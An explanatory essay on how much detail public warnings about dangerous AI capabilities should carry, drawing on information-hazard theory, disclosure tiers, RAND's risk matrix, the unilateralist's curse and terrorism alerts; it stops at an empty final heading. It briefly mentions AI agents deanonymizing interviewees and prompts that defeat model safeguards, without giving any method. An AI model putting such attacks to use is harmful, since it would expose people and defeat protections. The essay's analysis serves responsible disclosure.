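# How specific to be in public warnings about AI capabilities

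## Why the amount of detail in a warning matters

A public warning about an AI capability is a public statement that an AI system can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Some warnings come from the companies that make the systems, usually in a model report, the public document on a model's tests and risks that many developers call a system card or model card. Others come from independent researchers or from AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems. Whoever writes a warning has to decide how much detail to include, because officials and likely victims need enough to check the claim and act on it, but attackers may read it too.

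*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents could identify people in a set of interviews that Anthropic had released. Publishing the full procedure would have let anyone repeat the attack on the same people, but without any warning, the next company might have released its own interviews in the same way. The paper shows that the attack works, on what scale, with what confidence and to what effect, but leaves out the tools, code and procedural details.

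### Information hazards

The problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition excludes false alarms, although they also do damage. Most of the types of hazard he lists, such as film spoilers, have little to do with warnings. Four are relevant, and an ordinary burglary can illustrate them.

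A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the code to a particular house's alarm. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as "people hide spare keys near the front door", which a burglar can act on without further detail. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. Burglars already know that people hide keys under flowerpots, but a front-page story on how many thieves got in that way last year may still send more of them to look. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy whole. Bostrom cites the bad role model, whom people imitate without written instructions. A television drama about a well-run gang of burglars might have the same effect.

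All four occur in AI. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is data, and the news that a model can do a particular dangerous thing is an idea. A full account of how a test team got the model to do it could serve as a template. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be more sensitive to share than ordinary testing.

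Attention hazards are especially awkward for anyone writing a warning, because a warning is meant to draw attention. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search widely to find the best one. Someone who publicly ranks society's weaknesses shortens that search, and a more accurate ranking shortens it further. Hiding the subject doesn't always work either, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

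### Specificity is not one dial

A warning can be specific about some things and vague about others. Suppose a bank writes to its older customers that this month they should expect calls in which a computer imitates a grandchild's voice and asks for money, and that they should hang up and ring the grandchild. The bank has specified the victims, the timing and the harm without explaining how to imitate a voice.

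The specificity of a warning is how much detail it gives about the kind of harm, the targets, the actors, the method, the AI model, the timing and the likelihood. Some of these details together form a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and which AI capability would help them. Likelihood depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance on a task beyond what they could do with the tools they already had. A model that repeats information found in any library may give very little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

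*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to work out which details help attackers and which help defenders. Attackers gain little from knowledge they would have found anyway or cannot apply. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the information but not to have discovered it. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the danger, if a remedy exists, and if the remedy can spread easily. Software flaws often meet those conditions, since a vendor can write a patch in weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and by his own account the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

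Applied to the parts of a warning, these questions give leanings, with plenty of exceptions:

| Part of the warning | Who tends to gain more from detail | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Defenders | They learn what to prepare for; attackers gain if the harm had not occurred to them |
| Targets | Defenders, if they can act | A class of victims can take precautions; a list of the weakest sites is a shopping list |
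| Actors | Defenders | Police and likely victims learn whom to watch for; attackers know who they are |
| Method | Attackers | It saves them work, while many defenders can act without it; those who must build a fix are the exception |
| AI model | Either | Regulators and users learn which system to restrict; attackers learn which to seek out |
| Timing | Defenders | They can concentrate effort; a known attacker may postpone |
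| Likelihood | Either | Officials need it to set priorities; "this is easy" is also an invitation |

Some numbers are safer to publish in a warning than others. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate AI search engines by planting posts online, gives the measured size of the effect but withholds the templates for generating the posts. It argues that defenders need the measurements to set priorities, while manipulators can already buy the know-how. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were more cautious about a risk model's raw parameter values. They thought the model's structure was often more useful to share, since the values may be more sensitive and apply less well to other settings. Both positions can be right, because some numbers help attackers more than others. An attacker who knows which step of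 an attack most often fails can decide where to spend effort, which a measure of how bad the problem is wouldn't reveal.

Researchers who publish this kind of work usually say that attackers could find it out for themselves. Both the search study and the deanonymization study make this argument. It is fair when there is good evidence for it, and the search study does cite an existing market, but the people making the argument want to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe reject outright one popular version, the claim that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

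Warnings could also nearly always include, with little downside, what the testers were able to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that if outside evaluators who work inside AI companies disclose the access they had and the limits they ran into, readers can better judge how much confidence the findings deserve.

### Al-Qaeda and the "enemy" who drew its attention

Writers on information hazards often cite a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later known as Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. It was among the files on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said the computers had been stolen from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message at length in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by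 the Combating Terrorism Center in 2009.

Zawahiri had been reading a book on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", because the enemy kept worrying in public that people could make them simply and from easily available materials. He added that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, that a germ attack often goes undetected for days, and that defence is very difficult.

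Those are the points an official would put to a legislature when asking for money to defend against such weapons, and they contain no method. He also took a reading list of scientific articles and other books from the book, and asked Atif to have someone obtain them. But he did not expect reading to be enough, and wrote that the fastest, safest and cheapest way was to find a specialist.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the enemy he had in mind may have been the US defense secretary, William Cohen. In November 1997 Cohen gave a warning that specified the agent, the city and the death toll: he held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

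The anthrax programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and never led to an attack. Its first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe and wrote back that he had failed to get a disease-causing strain and was short of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, took over at a laboratory in Kandahar but had to abandon it when the invasion began. He tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

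Accounts differ on how close it came. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the two men did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Pita and Gunaratna's account seems more reliable on Rauf, since it draws on his own letters and on interviews with members of the intelligence service that questioned him. The public evidence on Sufaat's months in Kandahar is thin, and Pita and Gunaratna allow that someone with the right training could have got further than Rauf did.

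Retellings have also exaggerated the story. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, state without qualification that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the programme. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, date the programme to 2001 and say that Zawahiri replicated methods from the journals and that al-Qaeda began to culture anthrax. They cite the Combating Terrorism Center article, in which Zawahiri, in 1999, asks a colleague to obtain the journals.

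The message is still striking evidence that an attention hazard can work as Bostrom describes, with a capable and hostile reader taking a warning as a recommendation. It was private, and Zawahiri had no obvious reason to flatter American officials by crediting them with the idea.

The 1999 message does not show that silence would have prevented the programme. George Tenet, the former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which was world news regardless of what American officials said. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's work on the group's unconventional weapons after 2001, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that its leaders picked weapons for their effect on a chosen target and cared little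 about how easy they were to get. If he is right, talk of easy materials mattered less than the message suggests.

One case also can't show how often warnings encourage groups to seek a weapon, because nobody has comparable records from groups that ignored the same warnings or were deterred by the prospect of better defences. The case is also weak evidence about whether warnings teach groups how to make a weapon, as opposed to drawing their attention to it. Al-Qaeda had the public literature, but was held back by problems with people, money and materials.

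### Teaching, advertising and being ignored

A warning can do harm by revealing a method to someone who already wants one, or by prompting someone to look for one. It can also fail because nobody believes it or because nobody can act on it, as with terrorism alerts that are too vague.

A US warning about al-Qaeda also met with disbelief. In June 2003 the government warned of a high probability that the group would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. No such attack followed. Mowatt-Larssen lists the possible reasons: officials had exaggerated for political ends, the intelligence was wrong, or someone had neutralised the threat. Outsiders could not tell which was true. Because the government had recently been wrong about Iraq's weapons, many people assumed it had exaggerated, and he concedes that the charge was hard to rebut.

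Withholding detail can also delay the discovery of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins would not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they kept the genetic sequence out of the public databases. Lewis and colleagues recount that this sharply limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. It also meant that scientists took longer to find out that the alarm was overstated. When other laboratories finally received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins would work.

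Proof is the obvious way to convince people who doubt a warning, but it is often the most hazardous information a researcher has. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because a practical demonstration can spread more dangerous knowledge than a theoretical argument. A researcher who follows that advice will have a weaker case to show a sceptical official.

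### Who reads a warning

The general public mostly needs to know what kind of harm is possible, how serious it is, and whether they can do anything about it. Potential victims, such as hospitals and banks, also need to know that the warning applies to them, what to change, and by when. Legislators have to judge whether the problem deserves a law, which depends far more on consequences and likelihood than on technique. Regulators need to know which model the warning concerns and how good the evidence is, and they can receive some of this information privately. Other researchers want enough detail to replicate or refute the finding, so their needs are closest to an attacker's.

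Attackers also vary in number and skill. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered facts widely, because those attackers probably know them already. Publishing even an easy discovery can be risky if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have made it alone. AI may increase this risk, because people who would not have understood a hint in a published warning can now ask a model to explain it, and more of them will be able to understand it as models get better at explaining.

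## Sorting what is known before writing

Someone who finds a new vulnerability while working on a US government contract has to check it against a classification guide, and may learn that it is automatically secret. Researchers outside government usually have no such guide. An unnamed expert in *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on biosecurity from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says these researchers need one.

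Without a guide, a researcher can still split the finding into separate items and decide on each one. For an AI capability, the items might include the harm, the success rate, the model's name, the prompts that worked, and the step at which the model most often failed. A small change in an item can make it hazardous. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) accept discussion of the fact that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders properly, but they consider a list of those suppliers hazardous. Similarly, they accept discussion of how well language models explain known biological weapons, but suggest that the models' ability to come up with new ones may not be an acceptable subject.

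### How much each item adds

Lewis and colleagues offer the best questions to ask of each item. The most important is how much the item adds to what is already widely available. They count an item as high-risk only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond that. "Widely available" is a stricter test than "public", because a fact in an obscure thesis is public but few attackers will come across it. AI complicates the test because, if anyone can use a model, its dangerous answers are in a sense already available. A warning then adds the knowledge that asking works, and perhaps the wording that gets an answer.

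Attackers often need several pieces of information, and a single piece is less hazardous if many of the others are missing. Lewis and colleagues advise the most caution with the piece that is hardest to discover, which may be a practical skill that no paper describes. In an AI test, that piece might be the trick that gets an agent past the step where it normally stalls.

Information can also make up for something else an attacker lacks. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme was short of capable people, so a fact that let it manage without a specialist would have helped it more than another journal article. This creates a problem for AI warnings, which often have to report that a model can stand in for a specialist.

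The answers also change over time. An item that is harmless now may become hazardous once a necessary technique gets cheap. Publishing an item early can also do harm, even if someone will rediscover it anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian try to quantify this harm with a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that others will discover and discuss in ten years. Publishing it today would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, which raises the risk from that design by half.

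They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but that looks like a mistake. The 5% was a share of the risk, so the increase is 2.5% of whatever the risk was. If the chance of a catastrophe was 10%, it becomes 10.25%. That is still a lot of harm from one publication. Rediscovery can also be slow, which strengthens Shevlane and Dafoe's case against the excuse that someone else will soon publish. Darwin, for example, had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did.

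The same list needs an estimate of how much each item would help defenders. Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking through the worst plausible case. For the botulinum toxin whose sequence researchers withheld in 2013, they think the worst case was a new terror weapon that would be hard to spread widely, so the benefits of faster research probably justified at least limited disclosure. In a 2001 paper, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and the worst case there was a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. Lewis and colleagues say the reasons for publishing need to be stronger when the stakes are that high.

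People who looked at the mousepox paper still disagreed. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might make the same change without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper would only help attackers, while some experts later credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Answering the questions won't always produce agreement, but it does show what people disagree about, which in this case was whether defenders would learn more than attackers.

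Lewis and colleagues also recommend doing this before the research starts, if the hazard is foreseeable. When people argue publicly over whether to suppress a finished result, attackers learn which approaches the experts fear.

### Three tiers for test results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests offers a more specific scheme, which divides the contents of a test report into three tiers. It reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member AI developers. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

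| Tier | Who sees it | Usually fixed | May move with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, general method, participants' background, methods and scores for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Detailed test methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, how testers boosted the model's performance |
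| Private | The developer, and sometimes the evaluator or a government agency | Training data, private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

The last column matters most to anyone writing a warning, because a worrying result can move an item into a more restricted tier. A report would normally name the models it covers, but if testing shows that one has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, the Forum advises against publishing which one. A vulnerability can also go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

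The Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish how testers boosted a model's performance, for instance by giving it tools or extra training. Many wanted this published because nobody can interpret a score without knowing how hard the testers tried. Others worried that it would show attackers how to do the same. The brief puts these details in the trusted tier, but adds that a public report might give the number of hours spent or the general approach.

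Some experts also argue that developers should disclose more in every category when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the test details give attackers little they can use. Outsiders also need those details more, to judge whether the model failed because it is incapable or because the testers did not draw out its full ability. One good demonstration is enough to support a claim that a model *has* the capability, and independent experts can examine that demonstration in private.

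This seems right, but it fits badly with the tiers. The best support for a claim that a model can't do something is detail about how hard the testers tried, and most of that detail is in the trusted tier by default. Also, if a developer publishes a full account whenever its model fails and a single line whenever it succeeds, attackers can work out from a short report which model to use. A fixed minimum for every report would reduce that signal, but would also mean disclosing a little more in the bad cases or a little less in the good ones.

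Companies also keep information secret for commercial reasons. Frontier Model Forum guidance keeps training data private partly to prevent misuse and partly because the data is proprietary. Both reasons may be legitimate, but they justify different things. A researcher sorting a list should write down which reason applies to each item, so that a trade secret isn't labeled a public safety risk.

### RAND's forms and matrix

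The tiers sort information by kind but give much less guidance on judging how dangerous an item is. Atanda and colleagues try to provide that guidance with a scoring system for the Meselson Center, which does RAND's research on biological threats. They designed it for the center's own projects, including work on AI in biology, and suggest that others adapt it.

The researcher in charge fills in two forms. The first has 10 questions, takes under half an hour, and goes in with the project proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard, and answering "no" gets harmless work through quickly. Otherwise the researcher describes the information, the possible harm, who might cause it and how severe it would be, then proposes ways to reduce the risk. The form also covers benefits, including those unrelated to the hazard.

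The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint, when the team should have a better idea of what it is finding. The team repeats both forms before publishing to catch unexpected hazards.

Some of the answers on the second form feed into two scores. Four questions concern likelihood, on a scale from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Four others concern the consequences and how well people could manage them, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set and uses the results to find a box in a five-by-five matrix, which assigns the project to one of four groups:

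- **Low risk:** carry on, with no restrictions.
- **Intermediate risk:** carry on, and publish the results without hazardous parts such as the method or sensitive datasets.
- **High risk:** carry on, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- **Critical risk:** do not do the research.

For someone who already has a dangerous finding, the last option comes too late, except as a reason to stop looking for more.

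Atanda and colleagues give the example of a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. Such a study falls in the intermediate group, so the team publishes its results without the method. Suppose AI testers find that a model can write fake parking fines that fool most drivers. They score likelihood 3 because they think misuse is about as likely as not, and consequence 2 because they think the losses would be small and mostly recoverable. They would then publish the finding, the share of drivers fooled and the advice to check with the council before paying, but not the prompts or the fines themselves.

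This is a reasonable answer, and people using the procedure would reach it without much argument. But averaging loses information. A project that scores 5 on one consequence question and 1 on the other three averages 2, the same as a project that scores 2 on all four. Anyone using the system should also look at the highest individual scores.

### A hundredfold difference in the same box

The likelihood scale causes more trouble at the bottom end. RAND adapted it from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for how intelligence analysts express probability. Atanda and colleagues reduced the directive's seven ranges to five by merging the lowest two and the highest two. As a result, a score of 3 means 45–55%, but a score of 1 covers everything up to about 20%.

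They concede that giving a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score is a weakness, because the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They warn that threats of little concern can end up in the intermediate group. The scoring can also rate a threat too low, as a made-up case shows.

Suppose two research teams each discover that an AI model could help someone carry out an attack that would kill 100,000 people. Each must decide whether to publish a summary without the method or give it only to health officials in a restricted briefing. For either team, publishing would let many more hospitals prepare for this and similar attacks, and would save 100 more lives on average than the briefing. The teams differ only in the chance that the published summary would lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

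| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an attack | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected deaths from publishing | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected lives saved by publishing | 100 | 100 |
| Net effect | 90 lives saved | 900 lives lost |
| RAND scores (likelihood, consequence) | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Better choice | Publish the summary | Restricted briefing |

Both teams fall in the same box, which Atanda and colleagues place in the intermediate group, so both would publish without the method. For Team B, that would be a terrible mistake. The right choice changes at an added chance of 0.1%, because 0.1% of 100,000 lives is 100, the number that publication saves.

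Nobody can measure probabilities this small reliably, and a team may not know whether it is in A's position or B's. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. For example, if a team thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible, its average estimate is about 0.5%, almost all of which comes from the higher figure. That means 505 expected deaths, far more than the 100 lives saved, so the team should hold back. It would also be very valuable to find out privately which estimate is closer before publishing anything.

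The calculation uses the *added* chance of an attack, which is also the subject of Lewis and colleagues' first question. If a group was already likely to attack and the summary would barely change its plans, publishing it adds little risk even though the overall threat is high. A team that scores the general likelihood of misuse could easily miss this.

Atanda and colleagues recommend judging unlikely but severe events carefully, calculating expected harm directly and comparing it with other grave risks. They describe the matrix as only one view of a study's risk. It is probably most useful for reviewing many ordinary projects quickly, which leaves more time for the few that need a calculation like this one.

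### Who makes the decision

Under the RAND scheme, the researcher proposes the scores and the center's leaders decide what to do. In difficult cases, the leaders can consult a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises.

There are good reasons to leave this sorting to the people closest to the work. They understand it best, and every extra reader is another possible leak. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted pointed out that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. But researchers want to publish, and their employers want the credit. A frightening result may also delay an AI company's product, which may tempt its leaders to call the result too hazardous to discuss. An advisory board is little protection against this if the leaders decide when to consult it.

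Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short. They suggest keeping internal records of decisions and the reasons for them, and perhaps publishing anonymised summaries or statistics. Funders could also act as a check. HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders* reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, advises funders to review promising proposals for risks, including information hazards. A funder can raise the issue before there is a finding, and has less reason to protect the researcher's employer.

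### When several people could publish alone

Even a careful decision can go wrong if several groups have the same information. In the late 1970s, outsiders believed only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

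*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this as an example of a more general problem. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who takes it is usually the one who rates it most highly. If that person has overestimated its value, the action goes ahead even though everyone else judged it correctly. This can happen even when all of them are sensible and want the best for the public.

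In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of publishing. Each estimate is the true value, *V*, plus an independent random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive publishes. If publication would really be harmful, the chance that at least one person publishes anyway is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(−*V*) is the chance that any one person correctly judges it to be harmful. Suppose the true value is −1 and a typical error (one standard deviation) is also 1. Each person then has an 84% chance of getting it right. With four people, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.84 multiplied by itself four times, or about 50%, so a harmful publication happens half the time. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that 24 people can keep a hazard to themselves and the twenty-fifth can still spread it. On these assumptions, somebody among 25 people would publish about 99% of the time.

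Real researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent and the true figures should be lower. The bias is still in the same direction, though, and publication is hard to undo.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. The people involved can discuss whether to publish, although they may not know who the others are, and explaining their disagreement may mean sharing the hazardous information. Each person can also require the benefits to exceed the harms by a bigger margin before publishing. In one version of the model, with four people, that margin should be at least the size of a typical error. They can also vote. With five people and the numbers above, the chance that somebody publishes wrongly is 58%, while the chance that a majority wrongly favours publication is about 3%. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine how it would go and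 act on the result they expect.

The reverse problem arises when any one person can block publication. If publishing would be worthwhile by the same margin and each of four reviewers has a veto, at least one will wrongly block it about half the time. Something like this seems to have happened to a report by Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, on whether AI tools could help dangerous sequences escape screening. James Diggans of Twist describes the review in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers' opinions varied widely, and the least risk-tolerant tended to have the most influence, because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied.

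At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, said that his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That focus may speed up agreement, but it could also leave out the unlikely catastrophes for which a matrix is least reliable.

Journals have tried a middle course, giving worrying papers extra review. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the National Academies workshop about a committee at the American Society for Microbiology that does this. It has asked for changes but has not rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. A committee like this can remove one hazardous item and let the rest of the paper be published, which is the main attraction of sorting item by item. However, its influence depends on whether people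 follow its advice. Imperiale had also served on the US advisory board that first recommended withholding the mutations in two controversial bird flu papers, and the journals, authors and funding agency did not follow that recommendation.

A serious objection to this deference is that many people who acted against the consensus turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists now get so much credit for originality that they may need more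 restraint than earlier generations did.

They also suggest that the vote need not be limited to people who could publish. This is especially important for AI companies, where the only people who know about a dangerous capability may be colleagues with the same financial interests. An employee who imagines a vote among colleagues will mostly learn what is good for the company. It would be better to also ask how some of the people the warning is for, such as a hospital's head of security or a regulator, would vote on each item if they knew what it contained.

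## Matching detail to what people can do: lessons from terrorism alerts

Many details that are safe to publish may still be of no use to the people being warned. The best evidence on what those people need comes from research on floods, hurricanes and industrial accidents. Officials can be as specific as they like about a hurricane because there is no adversary who could use the details.

### What people need before they act

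Mileti and Sorenson (1990), in *Communication of emergency public warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings and how people responded to them, and found that wording strongly influences whether people protect themselves. A good warning covers the hazard, the place, the time, who is giving the warning, and what to do. Most of these need more detail than officials might expect. A warning that a dam may break should also include how high and how fast the water will come, so that people can see why they have to leave. "Go to high ground" is too vague because people differ on what counts as high, so it would be better to tell them to get higher than the roof of the town hall.

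They also reject the common advice to keep warnings short. People facing a catastrophe want information, and they fill any gaps officials leave by asking relatives and neighbours, who may be wrong. This matters to anyone deliberately leaving things out of an AI warning, because readers who aren't told what to do will look for advice elsewhere, and some of what they find will be bad.

Officials can give specific advice even when they know little about the hazard. They may not know which buildings will survive an earthquake, but still know that most people would be safer at home. Similarly, an AI developer can admit that it doesn't know whether anyone will misuse a model and still tell banks which check to add.

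Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, explain why a missing detail can stop people from acting. Someone who receives a warning typically works through a series of questions:

1. Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best?
5. Do I need to do it now?

People who can't answer one of these questions tend to look for more information and may keep looking until it is too late. They rarely panic, contrary to popular belief. Lindell and Perry write that bad decisions in disasters come more often from poor information than from poor thinking. Their example is the notice to boil drinking water, which often doesn't specify whether people also need to boil water for ice, coffee or brushing their teeth.

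A source with enough credibility or power can skip some of the questions. If the police order people out of a street, many will go without an explanation. An AI company warning about its own product probably lacks that authority, so it has to answer more of the questions.

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) go further in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, arguing that public campaigns should emphasise what to do about a risk instead of the risk itself. Their evidence is a telephone survey of 3,300 American households in 2007 and 2008, with a response rate of 35%. They asked whether people had made four kinds of preparation for a disaster: an emergency plan, a stock of supplies, safety purchases, and copies of important documents. On average, respondents had made 1.2 of the four.

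They then estimated how well different kinds of information predicted preparation, both directly and through other factors such as knowledge. Adding up the effects in their model gives these rough figures:

| One more... | Extra preparations made |
|---|---|
| kind of preparation that people knew someone else had made | 0.4 |
| kind of preparation that people had received information about | 0.2 |
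| source or channel that the information came from | 0.05 |

The first two rows support telling people what to do and showing them that others have done it. The third only weakly supports Wood and colleagues' advice to repeat the message through many channels, especially since they counted sources and channels but not repetitions. All the figures are correlations. People who have stockpiled food may simply be more likely to have friends who do the same, or to notice when their friends do.

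The study also can't show that talking about actions works better than talking about risk, because its model did not include how much risk people thought they faced. Wood and colleagues leave that comparison to future research. Lindell and Perry report that people who think they are in more danger are usually more likely to evacuate or prepare, although their opinion of the protective action sometimes matters more. A warning probably needs to describe both the danger and the protective action, and one sentence on the action is too little after three pages on the danger.

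### From colours to expiry dates

Terrorism alerts are closer to AI warnings, because the people behind the threat can read them. From 2002 to 2011 the US government rated the threat as one of five colours, from green to red. When officials raised the level from yellow to orange, the public learned that they were more worried, but usually not what might happen, where, when, or what to do. The national level also never fell to either of the two lowest colours, so people had no normal level to compare it with. The Department of Homeland Security eventually concluded that the colours gave the public too little practical information.

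Some of this vagueness protected intelligence sources. But leaving out the advice doesn't protect a source, and advice was what people most lacked.

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded threat levels. Its alerts are supposed to summarise the threat, including the region or type of target if officials know it, describe what officials are doing, and recommend steps for the public. Each alert also has an expiry date, which officials can extend if the threat continues.

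This is much closer to what Mileti and Sorenson recommend, but it only works when officials know about a fairly specific threat. For years the department issued no alerts. It later added the bulletin, which describes general trends in terrorism rather than a particular plot. Most warnings about AI capabilities would have to be similarly general.

### The Moscow alert of March 2024

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow published a fairly specific warning about a plot. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Warns of 'Imminent' Terrorist Attack* (2024), the embassy said it was monitoring reports that extremists had "imminent plans to target large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts". The Kyiv Independent's *US Embassy in Russia issues warning of potential terror attack in Moscow* noted that the embassy did not say what kind of threat it was or who might be behind it.

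| Part of the warning | What the embassy told the public | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An attack on a large gathering | The kind of attack |
| Place | Moscow, including concerts | The names of any venues |
| Time | The next 48 hours | What to do after that |
| Plotters | "Extremists" | Which group |
| Source | "Reports" | Where the reports came from |
| Advice | Avoid large gatherings, follow local media, be aware of your surroundings | How to judge which gatherings were too large |

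On 22 March, 15 days after the alert, four gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city. CBS News' *19 convicted over Moscow concert hall attack claimed by ISIS* reports 149 dead and more than 600 wounded.

The embassy was right about the type of target but wrong about the timing. Someone who followed its advice could have gone to the concert, because the 48 hours had ended 13 days earlier. The short window made the advice easier to follow, but readers can easily mistake the end of a warning for an all-clear. An author who sets an end date should explain what it means.

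American officials gave the Russian government more detail than they gave the public. Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure*, citing the Washington Post, reports that they named Crocus City Hall as a potential target a day before the public alert. The article adds that countries rarely share such information with an adversary, because it may reveal how they got it. *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, a news report reposted by MCAC, a Maryland government centre, says the private warning was also imprecise about timing, suggesting an attack within days.

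Russian officials claimed that the American warnings had been too general to help. Unnamed US officials said Washington had named the hall, though they had their own reasons to want people to believe that. If they are right, the Russian authorities had enough information to protect the building, at least for the first few days.

The embassy could have published the name of the hall, but concertgoers could only stay at home, and the word "concerts" was enough for that. The police needed to know which hall it was so that they could put guards on the door. Publishing the name might also have sent the gunmen to a different venue or exposed an intelligence source.

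Leaving out the venue still made the public alert harder to follow. It asked people to avoid every concert in Moscow, which few would do for long. Avoiding one hall for two weeks would have been much easier. Authors who withhold this kind of detail should expect fewer people to comply, or people to comply for less time.

Even a very precise warning would have had trouble convincing readers who distrusted the sender. The Kyiv Independent reports that Vladimir Putin dismissed Western warnings as "outright blackmail" days before the attack. Afterward, some people took the accuracy of the embassy's alert as a sign of US guilt. PolitiFact debunked a post on X claiming that the alert proved the US was responsible.

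Iran seems to have received a specific warning too. US security sources quoted by Kyiv Post say that in January 2024 they gave Iran enough detail to help disrupt an Islamic State attack in Kerman, where suicide bombers killed at least 95 people. Outsiders can't tell what Iran did with the information.

### The no double standard rule

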